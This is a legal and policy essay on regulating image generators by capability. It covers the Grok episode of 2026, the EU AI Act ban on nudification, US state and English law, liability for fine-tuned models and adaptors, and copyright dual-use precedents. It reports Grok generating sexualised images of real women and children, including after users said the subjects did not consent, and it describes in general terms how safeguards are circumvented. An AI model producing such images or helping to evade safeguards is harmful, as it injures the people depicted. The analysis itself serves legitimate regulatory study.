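# Regulating generative models by capability rather than content: definitions, overreach and legitimate uses

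## What does it mean to regulate a capability instead of content?

A generative model is a computer program trained on many examples to produce new text, images, video or code. Most law on harmful media is older than these programs and applies to finished items, such as a picture, which a court, regulator or platform judges after someone makes or shares it. In the last few years, legislatures, regulators and companies have added rules that restrict or forbid the program itself because of what it can produce. Many of these rules cover programs that make sexual images of real people or of children. Others cover the most advanced general-purpose models, which could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.

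### The Grok episode

Events on the social network X in early 2026 show the older and the newer kind of rule side by side. Anyone on X could ask the public account of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result publicly. From late December 2025, users asked it in great numbers to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Interest rose sharply when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

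Estimates of how many of these pictures were sexual depend on who counted and how. The three reporters, writing for The New York Times, ran 525,000 of them through one AI model that picked out women and another that judged whether an image was sexual. They checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 1.8 million pictures, 41 percent of the total, were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, classed 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised and extrapolated to just over three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of about 23,000.

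Neither figure is a count of illegal images. The centre treated a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. Legal categories are narrower. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is an intimate image of a real, identifiable adult that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts the sexual abuse of a person under eighteen, regardless of consent, and some definitions include depictions of children who do not exist. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images, but the centre's method does not support that description because a child in swimwear counted towards the total.

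X's response changed as the outcry grew. The news report *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* says that X's safety team first promised to remove illegal images and suspend accounts, and warned that prompting Grok for illegal content would bring the same consequences as uploading it. VOI's *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users* reports that Musk gave the same warning in reply to a post that compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing. On 8 January X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly.

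On 14 January the company announced two more measures, quoted by the German broadcaster DW. X would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for every user. It would also block, by location, the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The Associated Press tried the tool the next morning. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that free users could still edit pictures through a button on X and through Grok's own website and app. A week later Conger and colleagues found that the public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but supplied leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

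Governments reacted within days. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, the Philippines prepared to do the same, California opened an investigation, and France and India demanded stricter controls. Regulators that had to rely on existing platform law moved more slowly. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act covers a chatbot's image if users can share it with each other or find it through a search, and requires age checks if it is pornographic. Otherwise, the Act generally does not cover an image the chatbot makes for one person in private. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, even though the same company's software was making the same kind of image there.

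These cases have been slow to produce results. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British case was still open in October, had been narrowed to X's duties on illegal content, and had produced no finding of a breach. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a parallel inquiry into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok before building it into the platform. Vergnolle notes that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under that law mentioned Grok. The Commission's inquiry still had no outcome in early December 2026.

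### Rules on content, use and capability

A content rule judges a particular output, such as an image, after someone has made or shared it. X applied content rules when it took pictures down, and the British duties on illegal content also depend on judging particular outputs. A use rule punishes what a person does with a tool and leaves the tool lawful. Musk's warning to users follows this approach, as does the British offence, in force since 6 February 2026, of creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent. A capability rule forbids or restricts a model, tool or service because of what it can produce. X adopted a narrow one when it stopped edits that put people in revealing clothing. Malaysia and Indonesia imposed a very wide one by blocking the chatbot, which also cut off everyone who used it to answer questions.

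Some duties fall between these types. The Commission is asking whether X assessed Grok's risks before release. That duty applies before any image exists, but it requires a procedure rather than forbidding a function. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is examining whether xAI put appropriate safeguards in place against harmful manipulated images. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model or service from giving a forbidden output, such as training that makes the model refuse or a filter that checks each picture before the user sees it. The regulator's inquiry comes closer to a capability rule, though it rests on the law governing the processing of personal data.

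Criminal law can step in at several points between a program and a published picture. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, list five acts that it may address:

- creating content
- possessing content
- distributing content
- creating or providing a tool or service that people use to produce content
- creating or providing materials that train others to produce it

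"Materials" in the last item means manuals and tutorials for people, not a model's training data. Possession and distribution offences require an image, and a creation offence requires an image or at least a request for one, but an offence of providing a tool requires neither. Police who find an image generator on a seized computer could in principle bring a case before it has harmed anybody. However, the court would have no image to examine and would have to decide what the program can do or what it is for.

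### The argument for acting on the capability

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues at length for regulating capability rather than content. It starts from platform law's assumption that platforms supply hosting, search and recommendations while users supply the content, which makes it sensible to judge items one by one and penalise whoever posted them. Grok on X does not fit that assumption, because the platform's own system made the pictures. Removing an image or suspending an account deals with one instance after the event but leaves the image generator available to the next user, so the work of moderation grows with the number of pictures.

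Other branches of law already treat a design as the source of harm when it makes the harm easy to cause and to predict. Just Security's examples include product liability, environmental law and indirect discrimination. On this view, the relevant fact about Grok was its capacity to "readily produce unlawful outputs with trivial prompts", and regulators should treat that capacity like a product defect.

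The first weeks of the episode support the part of the argument about takedown. The account posted 4.4 million images in nine days, more than five a second. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the Center for Countering Digital Hate's finding that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January. Images from deleted posts also stayed reachable at their direct web addresses. The sample is small, about 29 pictures out of 101, but pictures of children are the ones a platform has the most reason to remove quickly. Restricting the function to paying users did bring the volume down. That change limited who could use the function without altering the function itself, so it is better evidence for control at the point of generation than for removing a capability.

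Geoblocking fails for a related reason. It restricts requests by the user's location, but the harm falls on the person in the picture, who may be elsewhere. Someone in a permissive country can make a sexual image of a woman in Britain, and it can circulate in Britain within minutes. Users in a blocked country can also get round the restriction with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. Just Security concludes that X should have applied its restrictions worldwide and that regulators should govern models "at the model level".

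All this assumes that someone can define the capability and restrict it. Agreement that an output is vile does not settle which of the software's abilities produces it, which complicates Just Security's argument that, since nobody defends CSAM, the only question is whether the capability to generate it should exist. Grok could redraw clothing on a photographed body, and X's attempt to define the unwanted part of that ability, "revealing clothing such as bikinis", left room for the leotards. NCII is even harder to define as a capability, because consent is a fact about the person depicted. Two identical pictures can differ in law if one subject agreed and the other did not, and any model that can make one can make the other. Sometimes the request itself reveals the lack of consent. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relays Reuters' findings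 that Grok went on producing sexualised images even when users stated that the subjects had not consented. A safeguard could have caught those requests, but it would not catch requests that don't mention consent.

The worry predates Grok. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) discussed preventing malicious users from gaining the capability to make harmful images, and warned that some interventions on image generators would probably flag much more harmless material than harmful material.

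Whether anyone can restrict a capability depends on how the software reaches its users. Mai and colleagues distinguish between models, tools and services. A model is the trained artifact, chiefly its weights, which are the numbers set during training. A tool is software that a user runs and configures, perhaps on a home computer. A service is run by a third party, and users reach it through an app or a website. Grok is a service whose weights xAI keeps to itself, so the company can read every request, block a result or withdraw a function overnight. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. After the download, its developer cannot see what users do with it or enforce any conditions on them.

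Users can also change such a model after its developer releases it. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a desired output, adapts the model to a subject or task. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and produces a small add-on file, a LoRA adaptor, that changes the model's behaviour when a user loads the two together. A few images and an ordinary consumer computer are enough to make an adaptor, and people share adaptors separately from the models they modify. Most of the argument in Just Security applies poorly in this setting, where there may be no operator for a regulator to order to act.

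### Four meanings of "capable of"

A rule against software "capable of" producing forbidden images can mean at least four different things.

Under a **bare capability** definition, software is covered if some user could get it to produce the output with some prompt, however much effort that takes. This is the widest reading and the hardest to disprove. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) observes that tests which sample a model's output show what it generates from the testers' prompts, but not what it could generate from others. Careful choice of training data does not rule out the capability either, because a model that has learned separately to depict children and adult sexual content may combine the two.

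**Propensity** is the degree to which a service readily produces an output. The phrase about trivial prompts in Just Security describes propensity. Two services can perform the same operation but differ widely in propensity. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked 155 face-swapping services to put a face into a nude image; 70 percent did so, and the rest had some guardrail that led to a refusal.

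**Specialisation** is the degree to which someone has adapted a model towards one kind of output, by fine-tuning or with an adaptor. It can leave traces in the weights that an examiner may be able to detect without generating any images. *Evaluation without Generation* treats specialisation as a narrower problem than capability, and a general-purpose model may have a great deal of capability without any specialisation.

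**Purpose** is whether somebody made or sold the software for this use. The evidence comes from advertisements, file names, messages and the places where the software circulated. Mai and colleagues stress that proof of capability is not proof of intent, and that investigators may have little of this evidence when they seize a generator.

Applying these readings to an ordinary image editor shows how far they differ. Suppose the editor offers inpainting, in which the user marks part of a photograph and a model fills the area with new content that matches the rest. People use this to remove a passer-by from a holiday picture or repair a scratched print. The same operation, applied to the clothed part of a body, is nudification, the use of AI to remove or alter clothing in an ordinary picture of a person. Assume the underlying model has learned what unclothed bodies look like, and the seller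 has added safeguards that usually work. The table compares this editor with two variants.

| Reading | The editor as sold | With a LoRA adaptor for nude images, safeguards off | Unaltered, but resold as a way to undress anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propensity | Low | High | Low |
| Specialisation | None | High | None |
| Purpose | No | Depends on who combined the parts, and why | Yes |

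The reseller has changed the purpose without changing any code. The adaptor changes propensity and specialisation, but its maker may have wanted it for lawful pictures of consenting adults. A system can also meet the purpose reading without meeting the capability reading, as a fraudulent "undressing" app does if it returns only blurred images.

The middle column also raises the question of which object the rule covers. Mai and colleagues describe a seized device that holds several models and tools, none of which is an NCII or CSAM generator on its own, though together they can act as one. An example is a general inpainting model combined with an adaptor trained on one woman's face. Nudification generally relies on editing operations that are individually harmless and common in legitimate software, so an inspector who tests each part separately may pass all of them.

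In January 2026, Grok had the bare capability to undress strangers in images and a high propensity to do so. It was a general-purpose chatbot, so specialisation is doubtful. Its purpose is arguable because xAI offered a "spicy mode" for explicit content, which is different from offering to undress strangers. A statute that required specialisation or purpose could have missed Grok, the service that set off the outcry, while one that required only bare capability would cover ordinary photo-editing software.

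## How do current laws define a forbidden image generator?

Legislatures have generally avoided defining a forbidden image generator by capability alone. The laws in England and Wales, Texas and Tennessee depend on purpose. Minnesota's law depends on what a service lets its users do, and the European Union combines a purpose test with a test of capability and safeguards. The United States has no federal offence of making or supplying a generator. Mai and colleagues explain that federal law covers the images themselves.

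### The European Union's test

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, added two entries to the list of prohibited practices in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce CSAM. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for the Swedish digital-rights site Femte juli, Alexandersson (2026) notes that the CSAM entry extends to fictional children.

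Read alone, these entries would cover almost any general image model, since some user could get it to produce such a picture. A further paragraph narrows them. Supplying a system breaks the law only in one of two situations:

- The forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- The forbidden material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can reach "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

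A site that advertises undressing people in images falls under the intended-purpose test. The foreseeable-outcome test is meant for products like Grok, which were made for other purposes. An authority applying it may consider a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities", so capability is evidence but does not decide the case. A result that nobody can repeat is not enough, nor is one that takes weeks of expert retraining. The test is close to a test of propensity, and a system with adequate safeguards passes it.

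EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislature's reasons. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces those of the amending regulation, and recital 12 is the most relevant here. It confirms that providers, the AI Act's term for those who put a system on the market, may keep developing the technical ability to make and alter images. It also lists possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, controls on prompts and outputs, classifiers and filters, limits on use, abuse detection, and a procedure for acting on complaints.

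The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material. The recital is more lenient and accepts state-of-the-art measures that demonstrably prevent it or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The difference is large at scale. A filter that stops 99% of attempts lets through 10,000 pictures in a million attempts. A provider could call that a sufficient reduction, but the people in those pictures could argue that it isn't reliable prevention. The article's standard is the binding one, so a provider that relies on the recital is taking some risk.

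Consent raises a separate difficulty because, as Alexandersson objects, a tool can hardly determine whether the person agreed. Under the recital, the provider of a system intended for intimate images of identifiable people should have a reliable way to collect consent and show that it exists. Someone who releases a model for download, unlike a company that runs a website, has no chance to ask for proof before a photograph is processed.

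The ban on NCII generators covers only images that show the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts, or sexually explicit activity. Recital 12 excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show none of these, so the ban generally does not cover an edit that puts a woman in a bikini, the request that made Grok notorious. The ban also does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, nude pictures of no identifiable person, or edits that leave the exposure unchanged, such as brightening an existing nude photograph. The recital lists virtual clothes fitting and medical simulation among the lawful uses, and in exceptional cases doctors may use such systems on patients who cannot consent.

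A separate rule applies to users of AI systems, whom the Act calls "deployers". A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so accidental results do not count. A film studio may keep using a system for lawful work even if the provider failed to install the required safeguards. Alexandersson takes the rule to cover a private person who makes a nude picture of someone on a home computer, though he adds that national criminal law usually deals with such people anyway. His reading is doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

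The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the bans apply are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so its official interpretation of terms such as "significant technical modification" is not yet final.

### Purpose in England, Texas and Tennessee

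The Crime and Policing Act 2026 created two offences in England and Wales. One covers making, possessing and distributing "CSA image generators", where CSA stands for child sexual abuse. According to Mai and colleagues, it applies only to programs and services that someone produced intending to create child sexual abuse material, so being capable of creating it is not enough. Covering possession goes further than the EU ban, which covers only supply and use. The Act also provides a defence, not yet in operation, for organisations that the government authorises to test AI systems.

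The other offence concerns a "purported intimate image generator", meaning a tool for making NCII. Mai and colleagues describe the British approach as a whole as based on intent, but "purported" fits that description poorly because it normally refers to what people claim a thing to be. It could mean that a court would consider whether a reasonable person would take the tool for a way of making intimate images.

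The two readings can lead to different verdicts. On the outside view, the seller of a fraudulent "undressing" app that returns only blurred pictures may well be guilty. If the seller's own intention decides the matter, they could argue that they meant to defraud customers and never to produce an intimate image. If a maker says nothing about what a tool is for, there is no claim to judge, and the prosecution has to find other evidence of intent. Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecutions for either offence, so courts have yet to choose between the two readings.

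In Texas, under the Responsible AI Governance Act 2025, nobody may build or supply an AI system if their "sole intent" is for it to make CSAM or NCII. Because the intent must be "sole", a developer who also had a lawful use in mind has an answer to the charge, even if the unlawful use was the main one. This protects general-purpose software almost completely, but it may also protect a cynical seller who adds a few harmless functions.

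Tennessee's HB 0769 makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess tools and services designed for the purpose of creating child sexual abuse material. The law does not require this to be the sole purpose, so a lawful side use would not obviously defeat a prosecution. It does not cover tools for making intimate images of adults.

### Function in Minnesota

Minnesota's HF 1606 applies regardless of the maker's purpose. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, software or other service from letting users nudify an image of an identifiable person, nudifying one for them, or advertising a service that does either. Mai and colleagues mention no exception for people who consent. If there is none, the law treats a service that edits only its customers' pictures of themselves the same as one that undresses strangers.

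The main exception is for nudifying that requires "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator". An artist who paints a nude body onto a photograph by hand in an ordinary editing program would seem to qualify, and the exception also covers the company that sells the program. The company loses the exception if it adds a button that does the same job in one click.

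The EU also measures effort, but its phrase "significant technical modification" refers to how much someone has to alter the system rather than the skill that goes into the picture, which is the basis of Minnesota's exception. A program that is hard to install but easy to use afterwards could therefore be treated differently under the two rules.

Minnesota's clause on advertising also covers conduct that the EU ban appears to miss. In the brief *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found "gateway" pages for 22 members. These pages put a link to an image-generating tool next to the politician's biography or portrait. The operator of such a page invites people to undress a particular woman but may not supply an AI system. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the EU rules cover gateway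 sites as well as the misuse of open-weight models.

### Six tools under five definitions

The differences are easier to see with the same tools in front of each law. The six below all concern pictures of adults:

- **Undressing site:** a website sold as a way to undress anyone from a photograph.
- **Guarded editor:** a general photo-editing service whose safeguards usually stop nude edits of real people.
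- **Open weights:** the model behind that editor, which its developer releases for download without the safeguards.
- **Private-person adaptor:** a LoRA adaptor that reproduces one private woman's face and body, made from ordinary clothed photographs of her.
- **Performer adaptor:** a LoRA adaptor for explicit images, made from pictures of adult performers who agreed to the training.
- **Face-swap app:** an app sold for fun that puts a user's chosen face into any picture, nude ones included.

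The table shows whether the supplier would break each law by releasing the tool. The answers are interpretations of each law's wording, and "uncertain" means the wording supports either reading.

| Tool | EU | England and Wales | Texas | Tennessee | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing site | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |
| Guarded editor | No, if safeguards are adequate | No | No | No | Uncertain |
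| Open weights | Uncertain | Probably not | No | No | Uncertain |
| Private-person adaptor | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | No | Probably not |
| Performer adaptor | Uncertain | Probably not | No | No | Probably not |
| Face-swap app | Probably | Probably not | No | No | Probably |

Tennessee's column is empty because its law concerns only child sexual abuse material. The law would cover the undressing site if it had been designed for pictures of children. If the site was designed for pictures of adults and a user uploaded a photograph of a fifteen-year-old, it would probably not meet the law's purpose test. The EU's foreseeable-outcome test would cover the site, and so would Minnesota's law, which includes minors. In Texas, the operator could argue that some customers upload pictures of themselves, which would be a second, lawful intent, though a court may not believe this about a site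 that promises to undress "anyone".

The laws differ most on the face-swap app. Its maker advertises it as entertainment, and most customers may well use it for that. Under a purpose test, prosecutors need further evidence, such as advertisements that hint at nudity. The EU's test requires only a predictable result that users can repeat and a lack of adequate safeguards, and an app that accepts nude pictures without any check seems to meet it. In Minnesota, the answer depends on whether moving a face onto a naked body counts as nudifying. Mai and colleagues treat it as nudifying when they discuss how to test for the capability. Purpose-based laws could miss many of the face-swapping services that agreed to make nude images in a study Mai and colleagues cite.

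The EU and Minnesota rules differ on the guarded editor. Adequate safeguards are a defence in the EU, but Mai and colleagues describe no such defence in Minnesota, so the outcome there depends on the word "allowing". A company that blocks nearly every nude edit can argue that it does not allow them. If a court finds that each failure amounts to allowing, the company would have to prevent every failure, remove the editing function or leave the state. The exception for skill would not help the company, because its users only mark an area and type a request.

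It is unclear whether the EU ban covers the open-weight release, because the ban applies to "AI systems" and weights are only part of a system. Alexandersson thinks the ban can apply to a person who modifies a general model and supplies a finished system for the forbidden purpose, but that it does not self-evidently cover distributing the weights alone. Recital 12 gives some support to a wider reading, since it mentions open-source releases as one way of distributing an AI system. If the weights do count, the AI Act's usual open-source exemption would not protect their developer, because it does not extend to prohibited practices. Minnesota's exception may protect the developer if running the model takes real technical skill, but that protection would weaken as other people package the weights into simple programs.

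Alexandersson is firmer about adaptors. He thinks anyone who makes a LoRA adaptor to undress people is the provider of a prohibited system and may not upload it. This is hard to reconcile with his doubts about weights, since an adaptor is also a file of weights and does nothing until someone loads it with a base model. His reading makes more sense if it rests on purpose, because an adaptor made to undress people, unlike a general model, has no innocent purpose.

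The private-person adaptor lacks that clear purpose. It contains no nudity and can make birthday cards as easily as sexual pictures, depending on the base model and the prompt. The woman in the photographs might have made it for her own illustrations, but a former partner could make an identical file and post it in a forum where people trade fake nudes. Only evidence outside the file distinguishes the two cases, so three columns are uncertain. Cases involving private people are no longer marginal. Mai and colleagues cite a study of the message board 4chan in which people who were not celebrities made up 55.8 percent of the targets of nudification, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies.

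Everyone in the performer adaptor's training pictures agreed to the training, but that may not be enough under the EU text if the new pictures show recognisable performers. The text requires specific and informed consent "for that generation or manipulation", and agreeing to the training of a model is not obviously the same as agreeing to every picture that strangers later make with it. The ban does not apply to pictures that show nobody recognisable. However, a user could also combine the adaptor with another person's face, and the EU would then have to decide whether the adaptor's maker should have foreseen that and taken precautions.

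### Who answers for a modified model?

In several of these cases, one person builds a model and another makes it dangerous by switching off a filter or fine-tuning the model. Under recital 12 of the EU rules, the original provider's safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them, unless those attempts need significant technical modification. A provider is therefore responsible for a filter that users can defeat by rewording a prompt, but probably not for a model that somebody has retrained on thousands of explicit images.

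Ready-made adaptors fall between these cases. The user only has to load a file, because someone else has done the technical work, but the change to the model's behaviour can be large. The original developer has to anticipate adaptors if the test measures the user's effort, but not if it measures how much the model has changed. The first reading would be severe for anyone who releases open weights, because no safeguard in the weights is certain to survive an adaptor designed to remove it.

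The provider's duties continue after release. Once people observe or report that users are bypassing the safeguards, the provider should take reasonable corrective measures. Under recital 12, what is reasonable depends partly on how the system was released. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but cannot correct the copies people already have.

Other parts of the AI Act have rules on changed systems, but none fits this problem well. When someone else's changes turn a product into a "high-risk" system, a category that carries extra duties, the original provider is no longer legally its provider. It must still give the new provider documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the product must not be changed in that way. But high-risk systems are lawful, and a duty to help with documentation makes little sense for a prohibited system.

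General-purpose models have another test. The CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* describes guidance under which a developer who modifies such a model may become a provider in their own right, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. An adaptor made from a few photographs on a home computer uses a tiny fraction of that. The threshold makes some sense for duties that apply to very large models, but it would miss almost everyone who turns an image model into an undressing tool.

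Mai and colleagues mention a proposal that fits the problem better. It would make liability for a fine-tuned model depend on whether the fine-tuning added a harmful capability that the base model lacked. If a developer kept nudity out of a base model and someone else trained it back in, the second person would be liable. The proposal is harder to apply to the private-person adaptor, because the base model could already make nude bodies and the adaptor adds only a likeness, which is harmless by itself. Together they can produce nude images of that person, which neither could do alone, so the proposal covers this case only if courts compare the combination with the base model.

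German criminal law can apply to image generators through the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting, which need no special definition of a generator. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined how those rules would apply if a user made CSAM with somebody else's model. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed hypothetical scenarios separately, then resolved their disagreements. The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of assisting, but only with intent, which can include knowingly accepting the risk that users will make such material.

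They concluded that when a third party has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last. The original developer is further from the crime and harder to link to it. This gives developers of general models a good deal of protection against liability for what others do with their work. It does not protect a developer who released a model without proper safeguards and whose users did not need to modify it.

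A hosted service's safeguards must be state of the art each time a user makes a request, while a downloadable model's safeguards need only be state of the art at the time of download, since the developer controls nothing after that. This is less demanding for open-weight developers than the EU's continuing duty to correct misuse. The paper still recommends hosted services over downloadable models, because a provider that keeps control can respond when it learns of abuse.

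According to the paper, terms of use that forbid CSAM do not protect developers, and a prosecutor could even use such a clause to show that they foresaw the risk and accepted it. The paper also concludes that a stated purpose that mentions nudity can help prove intent if other circumstances suggest misuse. The maker of the performer adaptor would have to describe it honestly for lawful customers, and that description could become evidence in a case about children. No court has tested these conclusions. The one about terms of use seems especially open to challenge, since a developer who forbids a use has at least not welcomed it.

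### Can weights count as an illegal image?

All the definitions so far treat the generator as separate from the pictures it makes, but another approach would not. In Britain and the United States, official guidance treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. Ofcom applies this to photographs and films, and the US Department of Justice applies it to CSAM. The aim is to stop people escaping a possession charge by keeping pictures in a compressed file or as a web link. If a model's weights were convertible data in this sense, existing offences would apply to the model directly. This would matter most under US federal law, which has no offence for generators.

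Much depends on what "converted" means. Opening a compressed file always returns the particular picture it holds, whereas a model's weights hold patterns learned from the whole training set, and the output depends on the prompt. If the ability to produce an illegal image were enough, every capable image model would count as illegal material, which is the bare capability reading applied to possession law. Mai and colleagues therefore ask more narrowly whether someone can recover a specific image from the weights.

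Models occasionally memorise a training picture so closely that a user can make them reproduce a near copy. Mai and colleagues cite an experiment that found 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training examples, the group where memorisation is most likely. That is about one in 3,200. Policy in debates about privacy and copyright also suggests that an image counts as recoverable only if it is easy to extract. The comparison between a large general model and a compressed file is therefore weak.

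The argument that a model contains its training images is stronger for adaptors. Their makers often use only a handful of pictures, and a small model that sees the same few examples repeatedly tends to store more of them. Research cited by Mai and colleagues has partially reconstructed the training pictures of a person's face from an adaptor's weights alone. Partial reconstruction still falls short of opening an image file, and most work on memorisation has dealt with language models and base image models. Whether training images can be recovered from adaptors reliably enough for a criminal court remains an open technical question.

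Even a positive answer would help only with adaptors trained on illegal images. All an investigator could recover from the private-person adaptor would be ordinary photographs of a clothed woman.

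## What do older laws on dual-use tools show about such definitions?

Video recorders, cannabis pipes, DVD-copying programs and hacking software are all dual-use tools, meaning they have both lawful and unlawful uses. Over the past fifty years, courts and legislatures have tried several tests for deciding which of these tools to restrict. Some depend on whether the tool has a real lawful use, and others on its design, how the seller promotes it, or what the supplier intends or believes.

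### A substantial lawful use

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because its owners were recording the studios' films and programmes from television. The studios wanted damages from Sony and sought nothing from the owners. They also wanted an order requiring Sony either to stop selling the machine or to make it incapable of recording copyrighted broadcasts, a requirement that would have regulated the machine by its capability.

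In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four against two studios that had sued over the Betamax video recorder. The majority borrowed from patent law the principle that the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not liable for buyers' infringements if the article also has substantial lawful uses. A recorder need "merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met that test through "time-shifting", or recording a programme to watch once later. In the studios' own survey, 75.4 percent of owners used their machines for this at least half the time. The two studios held the rights to well under 10 percent of television programming, so a victory for them would also have restricted the recording of programmes owned by others.

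The majority declined to say how much lawful use is enough, and that question became important with file-sharing software. Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. According to FindLaw's text of the judgment in their case, a statistician found that nearly 90 percent of the files on one network were copyrighted. A federal appeals court still ruled for the companies. It reasoned that the software had lawful uses and that, without a central server, neither company knew about particular infringements in time to act. Under that reasoning, a company could protect itself from liability by designing a system that kept it from learning about infringements.

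The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Under *Sony*, courts cannot presume bad intent from the product alone, but they can consider other evidence. A company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringements, whatever else the product can do. StreamCast had advertised to users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued, and had drafted an advertisement asking what they would do to "get around" its coming fees. Neither StreamCast nor Grokster had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising as copying grew. In a footnote, the Court added that failing to filter would not be enough without other evidence of intent.

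The justices disagreed about whether the software would have passed the *Sony* test. Justice Breyer and two colleagues thought it would. They put its lawful use at about 10 percent, close to the 9 percent of Betamax recordings that copyright owners had clearly authorised, and expected the share to grow. Justice Ginsburg and two others found the evidence of lawful use too anecdotal. The 9 percent figure understates the lawful use in *Sony* because it leaves out the unauthorised time-shifting that the majority in that case also counted as lawful. But Breyer's defence of a lenient rule does not depend on the figure. He argued that inventors need to know before release whether they will be liable, and that judges are badly placed to settle technical disputes, such as the experts' disagreement in this case over whether a filter would work.

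The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) made the rule even more lenient. In about two years, Cox, an internet provider, received 163,148 notices of piracy on its customers' connections. According to the record companies, it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Seven justices held that a provider is liable only if it encourages infringement or offers a service "tailored to" it. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) observes that the majority seemingly abandoned an older test based on knowledge and material contribution. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the breadth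 of the rule. A provider could now safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that his last provider cut him off for years of piracy.

### Design, limited other purpose or marketing

Congress wrote a stricter test in 1998 for tools that break digital locks, such as the encryption on a DVD. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, as printed in *Copyright Law of the United States*, forbids supplying a technology, product or service that meets any one of three conditions:

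- Someone "primarily designed or produced" it to get around a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.
- It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from getting around such a measure.
- The supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for getting around such a measure.

Meeting one condition is enough, so a product with many lawful uses can still be prohibited because of its design or marketing. The prohibition also covers any "component, or part thereof", so a seller can't avoid it by putting a lock-breaking function inside a larger program.

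The section defines the forbidden purpose as breaking the lock, a technical operation, rather than the copyright infringement that may follow. A federal court in California applied it that way in 2004 to 321 Studios, whose software copied DVDs. The company argued that customers were making lawful backups of discs they had bought, an argument much like the one that had succeeded in the Betamax case. The judge rejected it, holding that what customers did with their copies was irrelevant because the part of the program that unlocked the discs had no other significant purpose.

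This approach can leave people with a right they have no practical way to use. Officials can exempt some users from the separate ban on breaking locks. But under *Title 17 Copyrights*, such an exemption is no defence to any other part of the law, including the ban on supplying tools. A user with permission to unlock a work may therefore have to write the software themselves.

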